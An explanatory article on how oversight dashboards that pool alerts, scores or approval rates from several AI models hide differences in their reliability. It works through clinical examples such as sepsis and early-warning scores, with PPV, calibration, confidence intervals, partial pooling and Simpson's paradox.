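# How aggregated dashboards hide differences in reliability between AI models

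## What an oversight dashboard combines, and what makes a model reliable

An oversight dashboard shows the outputs or working condition of several AI models on one screen so that one person, the overseer, can monitor them all. The overseer decides when to act on an output, when to check it and when to intervene. Hospitals use these dashboards for models that predict illness or read scans, and software companies use them for language models they buy from several suppliers. The models that feed a dashboard are called its component models. They may differ widely in how often they are right, and combining them on one screen can hide the difference.

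A nurse in a hospital's monitoring centre might work from a single list of alerts from three models. One flags possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), another flags patients likely to fall, and the third flags general deterioration. Each row gives the patient, ward and time, but not the model that raised the alert. If the sepsis model is usually wrong and the falls model is usually right, the nurse has no way to treat their alerts differently.

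Although the list is invented, real teams do this job. UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022) describes a central team that watches AI-flagged patients for 12 hospitals in Colorado, with one critical-care physician and four nurses working at a time. The hospital group's data scientists started from two commercial models, one for sepsis and one for deterioration. Its leaders chose to miss as few patients as possible, which meant 61 flagged patients a day for every one or two who deteriorated. The group was already applying the lessons to bedsores and falls.

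### Three ways of merging models

A pooled alert list puts every model's alerts into one queue without showing which model raised each one, so readers can't weigh an alert by its model's past performance. A patient may also be missing from the list either because a model found nothing or because it never ran, and the list doesn't show which. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that 92 of 607 model runs at the Montreal Heart Institute failed over about six weeks, all because the retrieved study contained no images of the type the model needed. Their worklist shows each model's progress for each patient and gives a reason whenever a model did not run, information that a list of alerts alone would omit.

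A fused score is a single number computed from several models' outputs about the same case, such as the average of their probabilities. It mainly hides disagreement between the models. The average is 50% if two models both put a patient's risk at 50%, but also if one puts it at 90% and the other at 10%. In the second case, at least one model is badly wrong about the patient, and somebody should probably review the case. Fusing doesn't have to discard all information about the separate outputs. *Cerebra* (2026) presents a system of AI agents for assessing dementia risk that joins risk estimates in one patient view but attaches an uncertainty estimate and a trail of evidence to every model output.

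A summary status is a colour, grade or percentage that describes a whole set of models rather than any one case. On the Montreal platform, for example, clinicians rated 638 outputs from all the registered models over 13 weeks, and 498 of the ratings (78.1%) were positive. That percentage alone does not show which models earned the approval, or how many ratings each received. A status may also measure something other than correctness. On the dashboard Salesforce built for its outside AI providers, a tile turns red when a provider's availability falls below the agreed level, so a provider can avoid a red tile even while its models give wrong answers.

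### What makes a model reliable

A model is reliable for a given use to the extent that an overseer can depend on its outputs. Reliability depends on several properties, and a model can have some without others. One set of counts is enough to define most of these properties. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women and counted a woman as flagged if her estimated probability was 10% or more.

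| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the model raises an alert, which is 414 of 434 in the first column, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, which is 414 of 578 in the first row, or 72%. The two are easy to confuse, but only PPV starts from the alert the overseer sees, because sensitivity is calculated among women known to have cancer, and nobody knows who they are when the alert appears.

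Both figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but discrimination does not. Discrimination is how well the model's scores separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Here, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation; ADNEX scored 0.91.

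Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives an 80% risk, about 80% go on to have the event. ADNEX had very good discrimination, but its probabilities were systematically too low. They add up to an expected total of about 353 malignant tumours, and surgeons found 434, or 23% more. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would not change, because the women would still be ranked in the same order, but no woman could score above 1%, so the 10% threshold would flag nobody and sensitivity would fall to zero. Conversely, a model that gave all 894 women a 49% risk would match the overall frequency almost exactly but would be useless for telling one woman from another.

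Calibration matters more when a dashboard shows several models together. An overseer who sees "70%" in two rows will naturally read the rows as equally urgent, but they aren't if one of the models gives probabilities that are too low, as ADNEX did.

PPV has a further peculiarity, which is that it falls when the event is rarer even if the model is no worse at its job. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the share of non-events that the model flags by mistake, and *p* for the share of all cases in which the event happens. Then

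PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For ADNEX, *s* is 95%, *f* is 164 of 460, or 36%, and *p* is 49%, which reproduces the PPV of 72%. If *s* and *f* stayed the same in a clinic where only 10% of tumours are malignant (they may well not, since the patients would differ in other ways), the model would catch 95 of the 100 cancers among 1,000 women, but it would also flag about 321 of the 900 benign tumours. PPV would drop to 23%, because benign tumours, which produce the false alarms, would make up a larger share of the total. At 1% malignant, PPV would be below 3%.

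A pooled list therefore mixes good and bad alerts even when its component models are equally skilled, because sepsis, falls and cardiac arrest are not equally common. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not mean that any single alert is likely to be correct. DeepRV, one of the Montreal models, grades the pumping function of the heart's right side from X-ray video. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the institute's own data, with a PPV of 27.7%. Its negative results are correct 95.8% of the time, so Kadoury and colleagues recommend it for ruling the problem out and not for ruling it in. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, from a US institute for healthcare improvement, describes a model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The model's AUROC passed the usual standard, but when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, it learned that most were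 wrong.

The last part of reliability is stability, which means that the model keeps behaving as it did in testing. Changes in patients, scanners or clinical habits can worsen performance without any visible fault. Software changes can do the same. The Montreal team found that different versions of a standard programming library processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. The team now ships each model with ten benchmark examinations so a hospital can confirm that its copy reproduces the original predictions.

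Weather forecasters use "reliability" narrowly, to mean calibration. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) writes "reliability, or calibration", and a forecaster's reliability diagram is a calibration plot. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists reliability and discrimination as separate qualities of a forecast. Research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, uses the term more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, with calibration as a part of predictability. Two suppliers who each quote a "reliability" figure may therefore have measured different things.

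### The track record

All these measurements are useful to an overseer when they form a track record, which is a model's measured past performance on cases like the present one, together with the number of those cases. DeepRV's AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.55, barely better than chance, in severe heart attacks caused by a blocked right coronary artery, so a clinician treating such a patient needs the lower figure. A PPV of 72% from 578 alerts deserves more weight than the same PPV from a couple of dozen.

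The Montreal platform keeps a similar record for every model, in a label that covers intended use, performance overall and by subgroup, known failures, calibration and the date of the last revalidation. No model reaches clinicians without this label. Many hospitals have much less. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions in its interviews monitored their models by ad hoc methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that about five years earlier his or her centre had monitored nothing. If no one has kept a record, adding a model's name to each alert does little to help the overseer judge how reliable the model is.

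### Why the overseer cannot work backwards

Suppose that UCHealth's 61 daily flags, two of them true, shared a list with ten alerts from a better model, eight of them true. Ten of the 71 alerts would be true, for a PPV of 14%. Two equally mediocre models, one with 5 true alerts out of 35 and the other with 5 out of 36, would produce the same total, and 14% would be about right for any alert on their list. On the first list, though, 14% is more than four times too high for the 61 UCHealth flags, which have a PPV of 3%, and far too low for the other ten alerts, which have a PPV of 80%.

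The general problem has the same form. If model *i* has raised *n<sub>i</sub>* alerts and a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of them were true, the pooled PPV is

*Q* = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *n<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *n<sub>k</sub>*).

That is one equation with *k* unknown shares. Even if an overseer knows *Q* and how many alerts each model raised, all but one of the shares can vary, within limits, without changing *Q*. The same is true of averages of probabilities and approval ratings. The 78.1% approval in Montreal could have arisen if clinicians approved of each model about 78% of the time, or if they rejected all 140 rated outputs of a single model and approved everything else. Approval is also not the same as accuracy. The ratings covered 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians look more often at flagged and discordant cases. Because many different sets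 of component models can produce the same summary figure, an overseer cannot judge from that figure alone how far to trust a given output.

An overseer can also check an alert by examining the case. UCHealth's central nurses reviewed each patient the model flagged and called the ward only about those they judged to be at risk. The patients they called about had a better than even chance of deteriorating. Hiding which model raised an alert does less harm if staff check every alert this thoroughly, or if the models are about equally good. The harm comes when the models are unequal and the overseer has to ration attention between them. The need to ration attention is probably the usual reason for building the dashboard.

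### Why summarise at all

Showing everything also carries risks. UCHealth first sent its alerts straight to bedside nurses, who were busy with patients already in trouble and could not keep up with 61 a day. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) similarly argues that people who monitor models cannot feasibly check every metric for every model by hand, so automated screening should come first and human review should concentrate on what it flags. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include alerting and prioritising among the ways to manage overload. They also warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. That warning applies equally to a merged figure and to a dozen separate screens.

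Pooling also has a statistical justification. A PPV based on only six alerts is too unreliable to quote, and estimates become more stable as cases accumulate. WMO's guidance to forecasters recognises this benefit but warns that pooled results can mask variation and lean towards the most common conditions in the sample. It recommends splitting results into fairly uniform groups, provided that each group keeps enough cases to give trustworthy results. On a dashboard, pooled results lean towards the model that raises the most alerts.

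People also find a fixed overview useful. Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, interviewed 16 dashboard experts, and almost all expected dashboards to survive for monitoring and recurring questions, even though users can now ask an AI system directly. One reason, which the paper draws from older work on cognition, is that a fixed layout spares people from holding everything in their heads.

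A dashboard can show both an overview and the details of each model. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical staff, then eight interviews about a working version. Their system, VAMOS, has a performance dashboard, summaries that expand on request and a separate page for each model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, its designers wanted staff to be able to set acceptable bounds for each metric, and users can go from the dashboard to the live figures for a single model, such as the one that predicts readmissions. If the bounds apply to each model separately, a failing model can breach its own limit while the average across all models still looks normal.

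## Measuring each model on its own

Separate limits for each model are useful only if somebody has measured each model separately. The work has a natural order. The team decides what a model is for and what counts as a correct output, collects cases from the place where the dashboard will run, and sets the models to comparable thresholds. Only then does it calculate discrimination, calibration and PPV for each model, with an interval around every figure. (This procedure suits models that predict an event. AI agents need a broader profile, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses twelve metrics.)

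### What counts as a correct alert

Before a team can call an alert correct, it has to define the event being predicted, the time window in which it must occur, and whether to count hospital visits or individual scores. The window and the unit of counting can greatly change the PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of the visits it flagged went on to involve sepsis. When the researchers instead counted every score above the same threshold and checked for sepsis within the next four hours, the PPV was about 2%.

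Both figures are correct. The 26% is useful to a team choosing patients for a watch list, and the 2% is useful to a nurse who gets an alert for every high score. On an oversight dashboard, it makes sense to count whatever appears as one row. If one model's record counts patients and another's counts alerts, the first will probably look better for that reason alone.

### Why the cases should be local

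Suppliers usually quote an AUROC, but it may not hold elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares Epic's own figures with those from 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For the first version of its sepsis model, Epic gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, while the outside studies averaged 0.65. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for Epic's end-of-life index and from 0.73 to 0.70 for its readmission model. The deterioration index scored 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80.

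The averages also hide large differences between sites. In one of the studies, the old sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues' results largely support this. Version 2 reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. But all four health systems had fine-tuned it on their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs without fine-tuning. Some other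 models also perform well at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 for Duke's Sepsis Watch model at four sites in a community health system.

Even a model with a good AUROC everywhere may need a different threshold in each place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's version 2, the University of Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. A threshold of 45 on the end-of-life index caught 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer in one study, and 23% among people aged 65 or over in another. Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to at least run a new model silently before using it, scoring local patients without showing staff the scores.

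### Matching thresholds: six scores at Yale New Haven

Most models can raise their PPV by alerting only on their highest scores, but they then miss more events. A fair comparison of PPVs therefore requires setting each model's threshold so that all the models catch about the same share of events.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) evaluated six scores that warn of deterioration separately, using 362,926 patient stays at the seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System from March 2019 to November 2023. The outcome was death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. Such a death or transfer occurred at some point in 4.6% of stays.

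Three of the scores were proprietary AI models: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS, are public scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. The researchers used NEWS to set comparable alert thresholds for the other scores. For a moderate-risk alert, they chose the threshold on each score whose sensitivity was closest to that of a NEWS of 5 (about 51%). For a high-risk alert, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7, where specificity is the share of non-events that a score leaves unflagged.

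| Score | AUROC, all campuses | AUROC, lowest and highest campus | PPV, moderate-risk alert | PPV, high-risk alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (AI) | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
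| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

A moderate-risk alert from eCARTv5 was almost three times as likely to be right as one from the Epic index, at nearly the same sensitivity. MEWS looks better than it should in that column because its scores are whole numbers, and the nearest available threshold caught only 43.7% of events. Counted by patient stay, eCARTv5 would have flagged 73,761 stays and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 that ended in deterioration. The Epic index would have flagged 121,471 stays and caught slightly fewer that ended in deterioration, 13,685.

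NEWS, which a nurse can calculate without a computer, outperformed two proprietary AI models. NEWS and the Rothman Index had practically the same AUROC, but NEWS did better when their thresholds were matched. It also gave earlier warnings. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning came 11 hours before the event for eCARTv5, 8 hours for NEWS, 1 hour for the Epic index and 0 hours for the Rothman Index, with missed events counted as zero. PPV counts a warning that comes too late to act on the same as an early one, so the record should include lead time too.

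eCARTv5 came first at every campus, but the order below it changed. The Rothman Index had a higher AUROC than NEWS at three campuses and a lower one at three others, with a tie at the seventh. The Epic index scored 0.856 at its best campus and NEWS 0.784 at its worst. A team that took one model's figure from each of those places would rank the two the wrong way round for the system as a whole.

There are reasons to be cautious about eCARTv5's lead. According to the disclosures in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and Edelson and Churpek have a patent on it with royalties. The team also calculated eCARTv5 and the public scores afterwards from stored records, whereas the Rothman and Epic scores came from live use, where data can arrive late or need correcting. This difference probably explains little of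 eCARTv5's lead, because when its developers scored the same stays both ways in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), the AUROC was 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live.

NEWS's smaller lead over the Epic index is less certain. In two of three earlier studies at other universities, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. However, one of them counted calls to the emergency response team as deterioration, and staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen the Epic score.

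The Yale data end in 2023, and products have changed since. Wong and colleagues have newer data, running to March 2025, but they compare only two versions of one product, the Epic sepsis model. At a matched sensitivity of 60%, PPV ranged across sites from 13% to 26% for the new version and from 7% to 14% for the old one. A hospital choosing among current products from several suppliers may well have to run its own comparison.

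### Checking the probabilities

A model that displays a probability, such as "70%", also needs a calibration check, usually done with a calibration plot. NEWS can't be checked this way because it gives points, not probabilities. To make the plot, the team sorts cases by predicted probability and divides them into five or ten groups of equal size. For each group, it plots the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean that the predictions were too low.

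Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot with confidence intervals to any single measure of calibration, because a model's predictions can be too low in one range and too high in another. An overseer mostly sees the high scores, and Churpek and colleagues found that in live use more patients with high scores deteriorated than eCARTv5 predicted, although its predictions matched the observed rates at low scores.

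Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size. If group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* of the *N* cases, an average prediction *p<sub>g</sub>* and an observed event rate *o<sub>g</sub>*, then

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>g</sub>* / *N*) |*p<sub>g</sub>* − *o<sub>g</sub>*|.

The Brier score works case by case instead. It is the average squared gap between the prediction *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

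Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)².

Lower values are better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 80 patients a 10% risk and 8 of them have the event, and it gives another 20 patients a 40% risk and 12 of them have it. The predicted risk is exactly right for the low-risk group and 20 percentage points too low for the high-risk group, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. For the Brier score, each low-risk patient contributes 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't, and each high-risk patient contributes 0.36 if it happened and 0.16 if it didn't. The total is 12.8, which gives a Brier score of 0.128 when divided by 100 patients.

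Although the ECE is only 4 points, a dashboard that lists only the 20 high-risk patients would show every probability 20 points too low. ECE also depends on how the team groups the patients, and it ignores discrimination. A model that gave all 100 patients a 20% risk would have an ECE of zero, since 20 of them had the event, but its Brier score would be 0.16, rightly worse than the original model's 0.128.

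Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare models that predict different events. A model that predicts the base rate *p* for everybody scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.09 for one that happens 10% of the time. It gets a better (lower) score on the rarer event without any skill. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the base-rate model's score and subtracting the result from 1. A scaled score of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 1 means perfect prediction. In the example, the scaled score is 1 − 0.128/0.16 = 0.20.

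### How many cases are enough

A PPV of 10% could come from 4 true alerts in 40 or from 400 in 4,000. The 95% interval is about 4% to 23% for the small record and 9% to 11% for the large one. These come from the Wilson interval, which works for small counts. For an observed share *q* of *n* alerts, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

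The more familiar formula, *q* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), works poorly here. With 1 true alert in 40, for example, it gives a lower limit below zero. Churpek and colleagues used the more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives about 3% to 24% for 4 true alerts in 40.

Collecting a hundred times as many alerts makes the interval only about ten times narrower, and alerts may accumulate slowly. A model that raises two a day needs 20 days to reach 40 and more than five years to reach 4,000. In the meantime, quite large differences between models remain in doubt. If one model has 4 true alerts in 40 and another has 10, the second model's PPV is two and a half times as high, but its interval of 14% to 40% overlaps the first model's interval of 4% to 23%. A standard test would not find the difference significant at the 5% level. The team can still act on its best guess, but it shouldn't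 display the ranking as settled.

The formula assumes that alerts are independent. Forty alerts about ten patients carry less information than forty about forty patients, because one difficult patient can produce many false alarms. Edelson and colleagues dealt with this by drawing one score at random from each stay and repeating the draw 100 times. Resampling also gives intervals for measures that have no simple formula. Van Calster and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from their data on 894 women and obtained an interval of 0.89 to 0.93 around ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91.

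Intervals of this kind don't account for a move to other hospitals or a change of method. For eCARTv5, the developers' validation on stored records from 21 hospitals gave an AUROC interval of 0.834 to 0.835, and the Yale study gave 0.891 to 0.900. At nearly the same cut-off, the PPV of its moderate-risk alerts was 9.0% in the developers' validation and 17.3% in the Yale study. The PPV of NEWS also rose, from 5.4% to 9.5%, so eCARTv5's relative advantage over NEWS varied much less than either model's PPV. This is another reason to measure all the models on the same cases.

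### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a way to steady the PPV of a model with only a handful of alerts behind it. The method pulls each model's figure toward the average of the group, strongly when the record is thin and hardly at all when it is long. For PPV, a simple version is

estimate = (*x* + *mμ*) / (*n* + *m*),

where *x* of the model's *n* alerts were true, *μ* is the group's average PPV and *m* sets the strength of the pull. It is as if every model began with *m* imaginary alerts of average quality.

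If the group average is 40% and *m* = 20, a new model with 4 true alerts out of 5 gets an estimate of 48% instead of 80%. The lower estimate is sensible because lucky starts are common. A model with 2,400 true alerts out of 4,000 stays at 60%.

Pooling is a problem when a new model really is bad. If 1 of its first 20 alerts is true, its raw PPV is 5%, but the pooled estimate is (1 + 8)/40, or 22.5%. A model with a true PPV of 40% would start that badly only about once in 2,000 tries, so there is already strong evidence that this one is below average. Yet the pooled estimate makes it look mediocre during the weeks when the overseer knows least about it.

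The estimates depend heavily on *m*, which should reflect how much the models really differ. If their true PPVs follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with variance *v*, then *m* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*v* − 1. Setting *m* to 20 assumes a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation is really 20 points, *m* falls to 5 and the bad model's estimate falls to 12%. With only three or four models on a dashboard, though, nobody can estimate it well.

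Pooling is most misleading when the models are very unequal. It is safer to pool only models that predict similar events at similar rates, to keep the raw counts beside the pooled estimate, and to test each new model's raw record against a minimum.

### Outcomes that are late, missing or changed by the alert

Every figure so far depends on knowing what happened to the patient, which can take months. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well the model predicts 5-day survival in the meantime. This can give early warning of a fault once the model is in use, but it doesn't replace the 30-day result.

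Missing outcomes are harder to notice. If staff follow up only the patients a model flags, the team can calculate PPV but not sensitivity, because it never learns about the events the model missed. Missing predictions cause a similar problem. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The study's 60% sensitivity applies only to the other 70%, so the model would have caught about 42% of all the cases there.

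An alert can also change the outcome that the team later uses to judge it. That study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one, which inflates the model's measured accuracy.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate if left alone. Staff treat them and prevent half of those deteriorations. The record then shows 20 true alerts and a PPV of 20%, although the model was right about 40 patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed PPV was about 65% below its true value and the observed sensitivity about 40% below.

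This bias affects some models on a dashboard more than others. A model whose alerts lead to effective treatment will look worse than an equally accurate one whose alerts nobody can act on, so a team that removes the model with the lowest PPV may remove the one that helps patients most.

Ansari and colleagues propose calculating the true PPV by subtracting *c*/*a* from the observed PPV, where *c* is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused and *a* is the share of patients flagged. In the example, the model flagged 10% of patients (*a* = 0.1) and prevented 20 events among 1,000 patients (*c* = −0.02), so the corrected PPV is 20% + 20%, or 40%. *c* is difficult to find because it requires an estimate of how well the treatment works that isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm that there are none. The method also assumes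 a single prediction per patient, so it can't be used for models that rescore patients throughout the day.

Withholding alerts for a random set of patients would give a clearer measurement, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favours a different kind of model, one that estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. For a model already on the dashboard, the most practical reference is often the record from its silent trial, when no alert could have affected patients' outcomes. That record becomes less representative as patients and treatments change, so it should include the trial's dates.

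## Choosing a summary figure, and how a correct one can mislead

Once each model has its own record, the team has to decide what the dashboard should show first. An overseer with twenty models can't read twenty records every morning, so most dashboards open with a summary figure (a single number, colour or rank computed from several models). This figure can be calculated correctly and still lead the overseer to the wrong conclusion. That can happen in at least three ways, each of which can be reproduced with small numbers.

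### The noisier model counts for more

Suppose a hospital runs eCARTv5 on one ward and the Epic Deterioration Index on another, and each model scores 10,000 observations. At the matched thresholds that Edelson and colleagues used for moderate-risk alerts, eCARTv5 flagged 3.3% of observations and the Epic index flagged 8.9%. The eCARTv5 ward would get 330 alerts, about 57 of them true (a PPV of 17.3%), and the Epic ward would get 890, about 56 of them true (a PPV of 6.3%). A dashboard that pooled the alerts would show 113 true alerts out of 1,220, or 9.3%.

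As with the mixed alert list described earlier, the pooled PPV is wrong for both models. It is about half the true PPV on the eCARTv5 ward and almost 50% above the true PPV on the Epic ward.

The pooled figure is also closer to the worse model's PPV, because the Epic index, with its many false alarms, raises 73% of the alerts. If two models with PPVs *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> each catch *T* events, they raise *T*/*q*<sub>1</sub> and *T*/*q*<sub>2</sub> alerts, so the pooled PPV is

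2*T* / (*T*/*q*<sub>1</sub> + *T*/*q*<sub>2</sub>) = 2*q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>).

This is the harmonic mean, which is below the ordinary average unless the two values are equal. Here the ordinary average would be 11.8%.

Because the pooled figure depends on alert volume, a change of threshold can look like an improvement in the models. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic index flagged 1.8% of observations, and 14.5% of those alerts were true. If the hospital moved only the Epic ward to that threshold, the ward's alerts would fall from 890 to 180, and the pooled PPV would rise from 9.3% to 16.3%. But the ward's true alerts would fall from 56 to 26. The hospital might reasonably accept that, since nurses would have 710 fewer alerts to answer. An overseer who saw only the pooled PPV would not know that the ward had lost 30 true alerts.

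### Errors in opposite directions cancel

Suppose that Model A and Model B each give an 80% probability to 100 cases. The event happens in 65 of Model A's cases and 95 of Model B's. Model A's probabilities are 15 points too high and Model B's are 15 points too low, but the event happens in 160 of the 200 cases, which is 80%. A calibration plot of the pooled cases would show a single point on the diagonal.

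The two models' errors are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 55% to 74% for Model A and 89% to 98% for Model B, and neither includes 80%. The errors also matter in practice, because an overseer who acts on any case with at least a 75% chance of the event would act on all 200 cases, although Model A's cases should not qualify.

The cancellation happens because the pooled gap is an average of signed gaps. If model *i* supplies a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the cases, with an average stated probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and an observed event rate *o<sub>i</sub>*, then

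pooled gap = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *o<sub>i</sub>*).

If two models each handle half the cases and have calibration errors of 15 points in opposite directions, the pooled error is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0. The problem gets worse with more models. If twenty models handle equal numbers of cases and have independent calibration errors, typically about 10 points in either direction, the pooled error will typically be only about 2 points. Adding badly calibrated models to a dashboard can therefore make its overall calibration look better.

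The team can keep the models' gaps from cancelling out by averaging their sizes and ignoring their direction. In the example, this gives 15 points instead of zero. The expected calibration error also prevents this cancellation if the team groups cases by model as well as by predicted probability.

A pooled Brier score doesn't expose the problem. It would be 0.16, which is what a single well-calibrated model would score by giving every case 80%. If the team corrected Model A's probabilities to 65% and Model B's to 95%, the score would improve to about 0.14, but nothing in the pooled figure suggests that there is a correction to make. (All this concerns models that score different cases. Averaging several models' probabilities about the same case raises separate questions, which the next section takes up.)

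### A change of mix can hide a decline

In the third example, both models get worse and the total gets better.

| | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 475 of 500 correct (95%) | 350 of 500 correct (70%) | 825 of 1,000 correct (82.5%) |
| Second month | 828 of 900 correct (92%) | 60 of 100 correct (60%) | 888 of 1,000 correct (88.8%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The total rose because Model A, which is still much better than the other model, went from producing half the outputs to nine-tenths of them.

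A team can separate the two effects by recalculating the second month with the first month's mix. With 500 outputs each, the models would have got 760 of 1,000 right, or 76%. The decline in the models therefore took 6.5 points off the total, and the change of mix added 12.8. In general, if *w* is a model's share of outputs and *r* its share correct,

change in total = Σ *w*<sub>old</sub>(*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub>) + Σ (*w*<sub>new</sub> − *w*<sub>old</sub>)*r*<sub>new</sub>.

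The first sum measures the change in the models and the second measures the change in how much each one is used.

The 88.8% figure is still useful because people who rely on these models did receive more correct outputs, and sending more work to Model A was a good decision. But it doesn't show that both models are working well. Model B now gets four outputs in ten wrong, which will be slow to show up in a pooled figure because Model B produces so few of the outputs.

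### JPMorgan's new risk model

A summary figure can also improve because someone changed how it is calculated. Banks use value-at-risk (VaR) to summarise how much they could lose on a large collection of trades. JPMorgan Chase's VaR was the daily loss it expected to exceed on about one trading day in twenty.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how this figure failed in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. At the end of that month, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, which immediately halved the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept enlarging the portfolio,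 which lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

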